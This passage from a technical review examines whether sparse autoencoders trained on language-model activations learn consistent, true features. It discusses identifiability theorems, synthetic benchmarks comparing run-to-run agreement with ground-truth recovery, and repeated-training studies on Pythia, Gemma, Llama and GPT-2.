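for every sufficiently sparse $z$. In words, decoding roughly preserves length. To compare two codes with $k$ active features each, the inequality has to cover vectors with up to $2k$ non-zero entries. If both codes reconstruct the same input to within $\epsilon$, they can then differ by at most $2\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\delta}$.

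In the four-vector example, $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular, and so are $c$ and $e$. Each pair on its own preserves length exactly. But the difference between the two codes, (1, 1, −1, −1), has a squared length of 4 and decodes to zero, so no $\delta$ below 1 works for all four vectors together.

Checking every set of $2k$ features is infeasible for a large dictionary. Nelson and colleagues propose an approximate restricted isometry property, which requires the inequality to hold only for the combined set of features that the SAE activates on each pair of inputs in the data.

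They estimate how well a dictionary does from the inner products between the pooled decoder vectors. These form a matrix whose eigenvalues would all be 1 if the vectors were perpendicular, and the estimate is the average squared distance of the eigenvalues from 1. In the example, the eigenvalues are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the estimate is 0.5, compared with 0 for either pair alone. To save computation, they use the $2k$ features with the largest scores on a single input instead of pooling real pairs of inputs.

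The score can show that one dictionary is better conditioned than another, but a low score does not prove that $\delta$ is below 1. A single zero eigenvalue breaks that condition, yet with $k = 40$ and 80 pooled features it adds only 0.0125 to the average. Ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M scored 0.183, which is compatible with several zero eigenvalues.

### When dictionaries and codes must nearly agree

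The second theorem by Nelson and colleagues gives conditions under which both the dictionary and the codes are nearly identifiable. It compares two SAEs with the same number of features and the same $k$, and assumes that:

- both have the approximate restricted isometry property with some $\delta < 1$;
- for every feature, there are two observed sets of active features that share only that feature, and any two features also occur in sets that don't overlap;
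- for each observed set, the codes vary in all $k$ directions, filling a region of positive volume;
- no activation is longer than some bound $B$;
- each code is the best least-squares fit for its active features;
- the reconstruction error is at most $\epsilon$ on every input, where $\epsilon$ is below a threshold that depends on the other quantities.

Some reordering $\pi$ and choice of signs $s_i$ then brings every pair of matched decoder vectors close together:

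$$\lVert d_i - s_i d'_{\pi(i)}\rVert \le 2\left(1+\frac{2}{\alpha}\right)\frac{2\sqrt{k}\,\epsilon}{\zeta\sqrt{1-\delta}}, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{1-\left(\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^2}$$

Here $\zeta$ measures how diverse the codes are. A similar bound holds for the difference between the codes, and both bounds shrink to zero with the reconstruction error. Like Hillar and Sommer's proof, this one first matches the flat pieces of the two SAEs and then finds the individual features at their intersections, but it works with small angles where the older proof has exact equality.

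The published version contained a mistake, which Nelson and colleagues found when they formalised the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The proof needs $k$ diverse codes that share a set of active features in both SAEs, but the original diversity assumption guaranteed this for only one SAE. Another pigeonhole argument, which divides up a volume instead of a list of codes, fixes the mistake. Lean has verified the main argument that follows from this step, but not the volume argument itself. The formalisation also showed that the bounds hold without the least-squares assumption or the non-overlapping sets.

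How small does the error have to be? The threshold is

$$\epsilon \le \frac{\zeta(1-\delta)\,\alpha}{8\sqrt{k}\,(\alpha+2)}$$

Since $\alpha$ is at most 1 and $\zeta$ can't exceed the length of the shortest code in the diverse batch, this requires the error on every input to be below 0.7% of the length of the longest activation when $k = 40$, even in the best case. The TopK SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.166 on inputs of length one, so a typical error was about 40% of the input's length.

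The value of $\zeta$ that the proof guarantees makes the error threshold far stricter. That value depends on the number of ways to choose 40 features from 4,096, about $10^{96}$, which also made the witness set so large. The proof raises a quantity of that order to the 40th power, so the threshold falls below $10^{-3900}$ of the longest activation. Real codes may be much more diverse than the proof assumes, but the ceiling of 0.7% would remain.

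Nelson and colleagues note that the dictionaries of ordinary TopK SAEs often contain pairs of nearly opposite vectors. If a pooled set contains both vectors in such a pair, they almost cancel when added, so $\delta$ is close to 1 and the bounds become very loose. This is one reason their modified SAE allows negative activations, which let a single vector represent both directions.

### A unique optimum, a successful run and a true feature

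Even if only one dictionary fits the data perfectly, training may not find it. The loss is non-convex, so gradient descent can settle on a suboptimal solution, and Hillar and Sommer leave open when dictionary learning converges. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compares SAEs with methods that compute a sparse code for each input separately, on synthetic data with 50 to 200 features. The SAEs did much worse, even where theory guarantees that the per-input methods recover the code exactly. Replacing the SAE's encoder with an iterative solver while keeping its dictionary still gave worse results than using that solver to learn a new dictionary, which shows that the SAE had learned a poor one.

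Disagreement between runs is weak evidence that several dictionaries fit equally well, since the runs may have stopped at different imperfect solutions. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation accounts for much of the remaining instability in their own SAEs. Better training can help in principle. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) presents an algorithm that provably recovers all the true features if the data follow the paper's statistical model.

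Reaching the optimum doesn't guarantee that an SAE finds the true features either. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the optimal solution for a simplified SAE whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder. In one example, three features have true activations of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, but the second and third point in opposite directions and largely cancel. The network's activation is (0.5, 0.2), which the optimal SAE encodes as (0.5, 0.2, 0). The reconstruction is exact and the code is sparser than the true activations, but it misses the third feature and makes the first look stronger than the second. Cui and colleagues prove that the optimum is unique and recovers the true features when features are so rare that an activation almost never contains more than one. An SAE that needs 20 or more active features per token is far from meeting this condition.

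The opposite vectors in this example violate the spark condition, so the example doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorem. Applying the theorem to a network assumes that the network's own features satisfy the condition and that its activations are sums of at most $k$ vectors from a fixed list. A well-behaved learned dictionary can't confirm either assumption. Nelson and colleagues picture an SAE as covering a curved surface with flat patches. Two runs could agree on every patch even if the network contains only the curved surface, and Nelson and colleagues don't claim to recover the process that generated the data.

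### Which side the theorems support

Hillar and Sommer's theorem shows that a dictionary with more vectors than dimensions can be unique, so agreement across runs is a reasonable goal when features occur in varied combinations and the dictionary has the right size. But the theorem doesn't support adding a penalty that pulls runs together. If the data determine the dictionary, runs that fit well enough will agree without the penalty. If they don't, the penalty only selects one of the dictionaries that fit.

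The near-identifiability theorem also supports pursuing consistency, but through lower error and better-separated decoder vectors. The impossibility theorem shows that PW-MCC shouldn't be the only standard, because the codes need to be checked separately. It doesn't support working with several dictionaries, because the dictionary in the theorem is fixed.

Those who accept several dictionaries can fairly reply that none of these guarantees covers an SAE trained on a real language model, but that doesn't disprove uniqueness. To show that several dictionaries are equally valid, they would have to produce some that fit the same activations equally well and explain why the differences between them aren't just a failure of training.

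## Synthetic data with known features: does agreement track truth?

We don't know a language model's true features, so when two runs trained on its activations agree, we can't check whether they are correct. With synthetic data, the researcher builds the activations from a known dictionary and can measure both the agreement between runs (PW-MCC) and the agreement with the true features (GT-MCC). The case for using PW-MCC as a standard depends on how closely it tracks GT-MCC.

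### A dictionary of the right size

The 16-feature test from the previous section used 8-dimensional activations, each a sum of 3 true vectors with normally distributed weights. Song and colleagues trained SAEs of the matching size on these activations from five seeds. TopK SAEs, with $k$ set to the correct value of 3, reached a GT-MCC of 0.97. Standard SAEs, which penalise the sum of their feature activations, peaked at 0.72 and then fell to 0.63. For both designs, PW-MCC followed GT-MCC during training and ended close to it.

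This is the main evidence that PW-MCC can stand in for GT-MCC, but part of the match between the two scores is due to chance. In eight dimensions, even random vectors are often fairly close to each other, and Hungarian matching picks the best pairs. Sixteen random directions would score about 0.6 against either the true ones or another random set. The standard SAEs ended barely above that level, where the two scores will be close whatever the SAEs have learned. The TopK result is well above chance.

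The data may also have favoured TopK. Normally distributed weights are negative half the time, and a standard SAE can't produce negative activations. The TopK encoder in Song and colleagues' proof keeps the sign of each score. If their experiment used the same encoder, some of the gap between 0.97 and 0.63 comes from how each design handles signs rather than how it enforces sparsity.

### Variance and bias

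Learned vectors can differ from the true features because of variance, which is error that changes from run to run, or bias, which is error that all runs share. Comparing runs with one another reveals only variance.

A little geometry shows how the two affect the scores. Let $d^*$ be a true feature of length one, and suppose that the matching vector $d$ in each run has a cosine of $c$ with it. Then

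$$d = c\,d^* + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;e$$

where $e$ is a vector of length one, perpendicular to $d^*$, that gives the direction of the run's error. If a second run has the error direction $e'$, the cosine between the two learned vectors is

$$d \cdot d' = c^2 + (1-c^2)\,r, \qquad r = e \cdot e'$$

With $c = 0.9$ and unrelated errors, $r$ is about 0 and the runs agree with each other at 0.81, which is lower than their agreement with the truth. If they make the same error, $r$ is 1 and they agree perfectly, even though each is 26 degrees from the truth. The runs agree with each other more than with the truth when $r$ exceeds $c/(1+c)$, which is 0.47 in this case.

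Song and colleagues report that PW-MCC served as a practical lower bound on recovery in their experiments. According to the formula, this requires the runs' errors to be mostly unrelated. By the same formula, a penalty on disagreement could cancel some of the variance by pulling runs towards their average. This would bring them closer to the truth if variance were the main problem, but it would not correct an error that the runs already share.

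Benchmarks for SAEs have the same weakness. Chanin notes that an arbitrary but repeatable function of an SAE's features would pass any test of repeatability. One measure in Chanin's audit removes features and records the damage to a classifier. With 500 features removed, scores varied by only about 3% across repeated evaluations of the same SAE, but they got worse as the SAE trained.

### Too many or too few features

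Song and colleagues also gave TopK SAEs 160 features to learn 80 true ones, with 8 active at a time. GT-MCC was 0.95, but PW-MCC was 0.77. Unrelated errors around the true features would leave PW-MCC at about 0.90, so they can't explain such a large gap.

Song and colleagues call the cause selection ambiguity. An SAE with spare capacity learns several near-copies of the same true feature, and different runs duplicate different features. Suppose there are two true features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, at right angles, and each SAE has four vectors. Run A learns $f_1$ three times and $f_2$ once, while run B learns $f_1$ once and $f_2$ three times. GT-MCC uses only the best match for each true feature, so both runs score 1. PW-MCC pairs all four vectors one-to-one. Two pairs match exactly, but the other two each join a copy of $f_1$ to a copy of $f_2$, so the score is 0.5. Nearest-neighbour matching would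 give 1, because it allows several vectors to share a partner.

In this setting, disagreement between runs is poor evidence that either run is wrong. It still makes labels harder to carry from one dictionary to another, but pruning duplicates might solve that without changing training.

With 80 learned features for 800 true ones, GT-MCC fell to 0.75 and PW-MCC to 0.60. Song and colleagues infer from this that both scores fall when an SAE lacks capacity. But the two scores aren't directly comparable, because each learned vector has 800 candidates when matched to the truth and only 80 when matched to another run. In a repeat with 20 dimensions, the scores were 0.74 and 0.62. Random vectors would have scored about 0.67 and just over 0.5 in that setup, so the SAEs had recovered much less than a GT-MCC of 0.74 suggests.

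### Why rare features agree least

In the experiments so far, every feature was equally common. In text, a few words and topics are very common and most are rare, roughly following a power law. To imitate this, Song and colleagues divided 800 true features into ten clusters of 80 and took the eight active features of each activation from a single cluster. They chose the cluster of rank $i$ with a probability $p_i$ proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. An SAE with 80 features then divided them among the clusters approximately according to

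$$D_i \approx 80\,\frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}}$$

where $D_i$ is the number of learned features matched to cluster $i$. With $\alpha = 1$, the fitted $\beta$ was 1.34. Since $\beta$ is greater than 1, common clusters get more than their proportional share. The most common cluster is ten times as likely as the rarest but gets about 22 times as many learned features. That comes to about 36 for the first and fewer than 2 for the last, although each contains 80 true features.

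This happens because the loss averages over inputs, so improving the fit to a common cluster lowers it more than the same improvement on a rare one. Rare clusters therefore get few learned features to cover many true ones, and each run can cover them differently. Common clusters also had higher GT-MCC, so here agreement and recovery both fell as clusters became rarer.

A larger version had 400,000 true features in 50,000 clusters. With 1,000 learned features, matched pairs that were active more often were clearly more similar. This trend was weak with 80 or 160 learned features and strong with 10,000. In the ten-cluster experiments, it almost vanished when $\alpha$ was 2 and a few clusters dominated the data. Agreement therefore depends on both frequency and how much of the dictionary is left for the less common clusters.

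The larger experiment can't show that frequent features are also more accurate. Each cluster contained about eight features, and each activation used eight, so features in a cluster nearly always occurred together. As the previous section explained, such data determine the space the features span but not the individual vectors. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same pattern in a low-rank synthetic model, where SAEs recovered subspaces but learned different vectors within them.

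In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoid this difficulty by activating each feature independently. They placed 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and trained SAEs to learn the same number of features. When all true features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance. One of the three was BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active features over a batch instead of the number for each input. Only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any feature it learned.

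When feature frequencies spanned more than four orders of magnitude, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other designs recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Missing the rare ones looks like a bias, since the loss pushes every run toward leaving them out. PW-MCC can't detect this directly because it compares only the features the runs learned, so a true feature missing from every run doesn't enter the comparison.

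Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage on synthetic data is an artefact of the simplified set-up. They base this on standard tests with real activations, where TopK SAEs with partly random, frozen weights did nearly as well as fully trained ones.

### Choosing the number of active features

Song and colleagues choose $k$ by PW-MCC because they expect agreement to peak near the right value. If $k$ is too small, the SAE has to merge true features or leave some out. If it is too large, near-duplicates appear and different runs learn different ones.

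To test this, they made data with 40 true features in 8 dimensions, 8 of them active, and trained TopK SAEs with values of $k$ from 2 to 16. Recovery peaked at $k = 8$ and fell faster below that value than above it. They therefore advise erring high on $k$, at about 1.2 to 1.5 times the best guess.

The experiment supports the advice less than it seems to. The published curve shows GT-MCC, not PW-MCC, so the claim about agreement relies on the link between the two scores in other settings. The set-up is also odd because eight vectors in general position span all eight dimensions, so nearly any dictionary can reproduce every activation exactly with $k = 8$. The uniqueness theorem doesn't apply, and random directions would score about 0.7.

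Song and colleagues themselves warn that a high PW-MCC combined with poor reconstruction may mean that $k$ is too small and that the runs are consistent but incomplete. In that case, picking the $k$ with the highest agreement would give the wrong value.

There are signs that this could matter for real SAEs. On Pythia-160M, the TopK SAEs with the highest PW-MCC had $k = 20$, the smallest value tried, so the search never established where the peak was. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, it selected 80 for both TopK and BatchTopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, arrive at a higher number for BatchTopK SAEs on the same layer. They use the average absolute cosine between the decoder vectors of a single SAE,

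$$c_{\mathrm{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}}\sum_{i<j} \lvert\cos(w_i, w_j)\rvert$$

on the reasoning that vectors which mix the same true features will resemble one another. In their synthetic data this score is lowest at the true number of active features. On the Gemma layer it is lowest at around 200, close to where the SAE's features work best as simple classifiers. The minimum can be broad, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trust the score more for ruling out values that are too low than for finding an exact optimum. Even so, 80 may be too low by this measure, despite having the highest agreement.

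### When the loss rewards the wrong features

The most important case for the dispute over consistency is when runs agree on a wrong dictionary. This could happen if distorted features scored better on the training objective than the true ones, because every run uses the same objective.

*Sparse but Wrong* shows that training can favor incorrect features when an SAE is allowed too few active features. In one experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used five true features at right angles to each other, with an average of two active at a time. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE limited to an average of two active features learned all five correctly. They then lowered the limit to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution, to rule out a bad starting point as the cause of any errors. The SAE moved away from the correct solution, and the decoder vectors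 for the other four features each picked up a component of the feature that occurred with them. When the correlations were negative, the component was negative too.

A two-feature example in the style of their proof shows why. Suppose that $f_1$ and $f_2$ are perpendicular and equally strong. The first occurs alone on 20% of inputs, the second alone on 40%, and both together on 10%. The SAE has two decoder vectors but may use only one per input. With the true dictionary, it loses one feature whenever both occur, for an average squared error of 0.1. Now tilt the first vector by an angle $\theta$ towards $f_2$ and use it for the joint inputs as well. The error becomes

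$$0.2\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

For small angles, the first term grows with the square of $\theta$ while the second falls in proportion to $\theta$, so a slight tilt always reduces the error. The error is lowest at $\theta = 22.5°$, where it is 0.059. No other dictionary of two vectors has a lower error under these constraints. If two runs both found this dictionary, their PW-MCC would be 1, but their GT-MCC would be 0.96 and one of their two features would be a mixture.

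The effect can be much larger. In a test with 50 true features, 11 of them active on average, an SAE limited to 5 active features had a squared error of 2.73. An SAE with the true dictionary and the same limit had an error of 4.88, so choosing between the two by reconstruction would discard the correct one. Correcting the limit later in training didn't fully recover the true features, but an SAE that started with too many active features and came down to 11 did find them.

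None of this establishes that the runs agree with one another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used several seeds to put error bands on $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ and on classification scores, not to compare dictionaries. It is reasonable to infer that separate runs would learn the same mixtures, because the mixing follows the correlations in the data, and those don't depend on the seed. But a theorem that training moves away from the true dictionary doesn't guarantee that every run learns the same dictionary. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ in the example appeared alone equally often, tilting either vector would work equally well, and the runs could settle on different wrong dictionaries.

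Having too few features affects an SAE in a similar way to having too few active ones. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that an SAE with fewer features than the data will merge correlated features because this improves reconstruction. The merging gets worse as the SAE gets narrower. They believe that nearly all SAEs trained on language models have this problem.

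One of Song and colleagues' experiments provides a direct measurement that fits this account. They kept 800 true features and 80 learned ones, made all clusters equally likely, and varied only the number of clusters:

| Clusters | True features per cluster | GT-MCC | PW-MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 0.742 | 0.621 |
| 10 | 80 | 0.747 | 0.634 |
| 50 | 16 | 0.740 | 0.651 |
| 100 | 8 | 0.746 | 0.665 |

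Agreement rose steadily while recovery did not change. Song and colleagues interpret this as evidence that clustered data promote more consistent learning. But features within a cluster occur together more often as the clusters shrink, and with 100 clusters of eight features, all eight are active at once. Agreement was therefore highest where the data gave the least information about the individual vectors. Runs that learned the same mixtures of correlated features would produce this pattern, although nobody has checked whether that happened here. The rise is also small (0.044) and comes from three seeds. It shows that PW-MCC can improve without any gain in accuracy, but it does not show that runs can agree closely on something badly wrong.

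Feature absorption is another distortion that the objective rewards. It arises when one feature implies another, as "dog" implies "animal". With the true features, a dog activates both. An SAE can instead learn a single "dog" vector that points along the sum of the two directions, and leave "animal" off whenever there is a dog. This gives an equally good reconstruction with one active feature instead of two. If the two true directions are perpendicular, the learned "dog" vector has a cosine of only 0.71 with the true "dog" direction. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measures absorption in published SAEs for Gemma 2, using features that detect the first letter of a word, and finds more of it in wider and sparser SAEs.

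An absorption rate is measured on one SAE at a time, so it doesn't show whether two runs absorb the same features. They probably overlap a good deal, since the incentive to absorb comes from the data. But Song and colleagues list absorption as one of the ways runs come to differ, and a run with limited capacity might absorb "dog" where another absorbs "cat". Absorption could therefore add to both bias and variance, and we would need to compare runs across seeds to find out how much it adds to each.

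Codes can be biased too. In the simplified SAE that Cui and colleagues solve, a feature's activation shrinks as its overlap with other features grows, so every run would underestimate the activations of the same features.

### A benchmark that could settle the matter

Most of these experiments are tiny or leave out correlation and hierarchy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a more realistic test in *SynthSAEBench*, with 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the features belong to trees in which a specific feature can be active only if its parent is. Features are also weakly correlated, and some are far more common than others. The SAEs have 4,096 features, on the assumption that real SAEs are always too narrow.

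None of the five designs fully recovered the true features. The best was Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size so that the smaller ones have to hold the more general features. A typical Matryoshka feature detected its matching true feature with an F1 score of about 0.88 at best, where F1 accounts for both false alarms and misses. Classifiers trained directly on the activations using the true labels averaged 0.97. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect the features, but the SAEs did not fully extract it, even though the data were the kind of sparse sum that SAEs assume.

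Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five seeds at each sparsity level, and for most designs the five scores were so close that the spread is invisible in their plots. This is only weak evidence of a shared error, because five runs could have the same GT-MCC and still learn dictionaries with different errors, just as two runs can have the same $c$ in the formula above whatever the value of $r$.

Computing PW-MCC for those same SAEs would separate the two possibilities, and it is practical because training one takes only 15 to 20 minutes on a single H100 GPU. If PW-MCC (agreement between runs) were higher than GT-MCC (agreement with the truth), the runs would have mistakes in common, and selecting SAEs for consistency could favour those mistakes along with the true features. If PW-MCC were about the square of GT-MCC or lower, most of the error would be variance or duplication, which would support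 using agreement as a guide to truth much more strongly than the small experiments can.

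## Repeated training on language-model activations

Researchers have no true dictionary of a real language model's features to check against, so they can only retrain the autoencoder, count the features that reappear, and examine the ones that don't. In January 2025, Paulo and Belrose released the measurements that started the current dispute. They published a revised version in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

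### Features that turn up in one run

They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. MLPs are the feedforward blocks that alternate with attention in a transformer. Every run used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. They counted a feature as shared only if it had a close match in the other run in both the encoder and the decoder. Two runs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on a feedforward block of Llama 3 8B, the largest model in the study, 30% were shared.

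Seven more runs on Pythia-160M showed that features differ greatly in how likely they are to recur. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in any other run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight other runs ($0.58^8 \approx 0.013$), but the actual share was about 35%. That share fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that reaches zero. They infer that some features would never recur, however many runs were added, though nine runs are few for such an extrapolation.

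Features found in only one run can still be easy to describe. Paulo and Belrose had Llama 3.1 70B write a short explanation of each feature from 40 examples, then use it to guess which of 200 passages activated the feature. Half of the passages did, so random guessing would score 0.5, and the average score was 0.72. Features that recurred in more runs scored higher on average, but many single-run features also did well. One that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters inside words. Paulo and Belrose chose this example for the contrast between the two scores, so it can't be used to estimate how common such features are.

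A good explanation also doesn't prove that the network uses the feature. Korznikov and colleagues measured an interpretability score of 0.87 for SAEs with partly random weights, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that even SAEs trained on untrained language models often score about as well as SAEs trained on trained ones. The Supreme Court feature may be something that one run found and the other missed, or it may be a pattern in the text that Pythia doesn't use.

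Agreement between runs fell when Paulo and Belrose made the dictionary larger or let more features be active at once, and rose when they trained for longer. Feature absorption gets worse with fewer active features and longer training, but both made the runs agree more. This suggests that absorption isn't the main cause of the disagreement.

### Agreement of about 0.80

Song and colleagues report much better agreement. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on the residual stream of Pythia-160M after layer 8, using 500 million tokens and three seeds. The best TopK configuration reached a PW-MCC of 0.82. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 features and two seeds, the best was 0.79. On Pythia, the other six designs ranged from 0.47 for the standard SAE to 0.77.

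As earlier sections mentioned, frequent features agreed more than rare ones. The range from 0.51 to 0.96 makes the effect look larger than it is for most of the dictionary, because both extremes contain few features:

| Activations per million tokens | Features | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
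| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

The three middle groups hold 99% of the features, and their averages run from 0.74 to 0.89. Features of similar frequency also vary widely in how well they recur. In the second group, the standard deviation is 0.30, so many fairly rare features recur almost exactly while others have no real counterpart. Paulo and Belrose found that their rarest features tended to have no counterpart, but that a significant number of unmatched features were more active than the average feature found in all nine runs.

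Song and colleagues also tested whether similar decoder vectors get similar descriptions. An automated pipeline described each feature in a matched pair, and a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7. Each average comes from only 20 pairs, and the top group is too broad to show whether 0.7 is a sensible cut-off for calling two features the same.

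Well below that cut-off, matched features can respond to unrelated content. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, which compares SAEs trained on different amounts of data, gives an example of a pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6. One feature responded to medical topics such as cancer, and the other responded to mathematical expressions and code.

### What chance alone would give

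As the synthetic tests showed, even random dictionaries score above zero after matching. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) explains why for a related score, which correlates learned variables with true ones across many samples. Suppose we match each variable in turn with its best remaining partner. Nearly every match is the maximum of many random correlations, so the average is positive. Hungarian matching scores at least as high because it finds the best of all possible pairings.

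The same reasoning applies to decoder vectors. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, and the largest absolute cosine among $n$ candidates is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2n)}{d}}$$

This slightly overestimates the true average, which is 0.15 for 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, as given earlier. For 65,536 features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, chance gives about 0.09. The scores of 0.82 and 0.79 are far above these chance levels.

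In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derives a chance baseline for nearest-neighbour matching and finds that it predicts the similarity of random dictionaries to within 0.03%. In a small transformer with 128-dimensional activations, TopK SAEs ended training with a similarity of 0.73, which was 2.44 times the chance level of about 0.30. On Pythia-160M, the same score would be about five times chance, so scores from models of different sizes are hard to compare without the baseline.

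Random matching would give practically no features a cosine above 0.7. In 768 dimensions, 0.7 is about 19 standard deviations from the average cosine of two random directions. The 30% share on Llama 3 8B may be disappointing, but random matching can't explain it.

Random directions are a lenient baseline, though, because a model's activations vary much more along some directions than others. Two dictionaries that had learned only this pattern would already agree more than random ones. A better test of whether runs find the same individual features would compare their dictionaries with random ones that match this pattern.

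Comparing agreement with chance can also show that training stopped too early. In Liu's small transformer, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* finds that, when computation is limited, decoder similarity can be within 1.5% of chance even though reconstruction appears to have converged. Someone who trained two SAEs only until the loss flattened could easily conclude that the activations have no reproducible features.

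High agreement can also be misleading. Liu reset inactive features during training, which is a common way to make them active again. Agreement jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below the level of runs without resets. Liu attributes the jump to the training procedure, not to anything the SAEs had learned.

### Why 0.80 and 30% don't conflict

The two headline results differ in almost every respect:

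| Source | Activations | Features | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream | 16,384 | PW-MCC | 0.82 |
| Song and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, residual stream | 65,536 | PW-MCC | 0.79 |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP output | 32,768 | Shared features | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP output | about 131,000 | Shared features | 30% |

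Two SAEs can have a moderate average cosine similarity even when few of their features are similar enough to count as shared. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.45 with one trained on 500 million, but only 2.2% of its features were shared under Paulo and Belrose's definition. The share rose to 29% for an SAE trained on 50 million tokens.

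For Pythia-160M, we can estimate how much of the gap comes from the measure. Song and colleagues report that about 83% of matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58. For the average to be 0.82, at least 54% of pairs must have been above 0.7, even if every other pair had the highest cosine its group allows. The share above 0.7 was therefore between about 54% and 83%, which is closer to Paulo and Belrose's 42% than the average of 0.82 suggests.

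In Paulo and Belrose's Pythia runs, the average similarity was 0.72 for features whose encoder and decoder matchings agreed on a partner and 0.33 for the others, so the average over all features was below 0.72. Song and colleagues' SAEs were more consistent, whichever measure we use.

Several differences between the studies could explain this. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with twice as many features on a different part of the network, and they used a stricter test that includes the encoder. Song and colleagues selected the $k$ with the highest PW-MCC, which was the smallest $k$ they tried, and Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as $k$ rises. The Llama 3 8B comparison also involves a much larger model and a dictionary eight times the size of the one Song and colleagues used on Pythia.

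Song and colleagues' claim that careful choices produce high agreement is therefore compatible with Paulo and Belrose's claim that many SAEs lack it. The result on Gemma-2-2B suggests that larger dictionaries can also reach high agreement, but nobody has shown how much the same tuning would raise the 30% agreement on Llama.

### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Both studies compared only a handful of runs, too few to estimate how often a particular feature recurs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. Each had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time, and was trained on the same billion tokens in the same order. For every feature in a chosen run, they could search the other 95 runs and estimate the probability that it reappears.

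The average was about 0.75. This is also the share of features expected to appear in another run, so it can be compared with the 42% and 30%, although it doesn't account for the encoder. Gerasimov and colleagues report two slightly different breakdowns for this setting, with 8% or 10% of features unstable (found in at most 5% of other runs) and 45% or 52% stable (found in at least 95%).

By their own thresholds, between 38% and 47% of the features are neither stable nor unstable, although they describe relatively few as lying in the middle. Many features do cluster at the two extremes. But for the overall average reappearance probability to be 0.75, the features in between must typically reappear with a probability of around 0.6. A researcher who picks one of these from a single dictionary has a real chance of not finding it in the next.

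Gerasimov and colleagues varied the amount of training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, while the stable share was still growing slowly at the end. At least in this setting, insufficient data can't be the whole explanation. Poor optimisation could still be a cause, since a run that has settled into a suboptimal solution can stay there however many more tokens it is trained on.

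The share of unstable features depends heavily on the network and the layer. With 16,384 features, it ranged from 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2 to 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B. Increasing the dictionary to 65,536 features reduced the unstable share from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. The unstable share therefore does not always rise with dictionary size, even though Paulo and Belrose saw agreement decline steadily as dictionaries grew. The stable share did fall in most of these comparisons, including at all three layers of Gemma-2-2B.

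### What the unstable features respond to

Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model explain what these features do. Unstable features mostly responded to the spelling of words, such as "wr" or "Tro" at the start of a word. Typical stable features responded to the phrase "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose, to reflexive pronouns, or to words for peace and calm. Among features with reasonably good explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable features and 11% for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of explanations for unstable features and 32% for stable ones.

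After seeing 100 labelled explanations of stable and unstable features, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of another 100 without being told what the labels meant. Stable features also had better explanations, with perfect scores about 4.5 times as common as for unstable features. However, not every unstable feature is about spelling, and some features for particular word beginnings recur in nearly every run.

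Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how much the features matter by masking some of them (setting their activations to zero and leaving the rest of the code unchanged). They measured how much explained variance fell, then put the resulting reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token.

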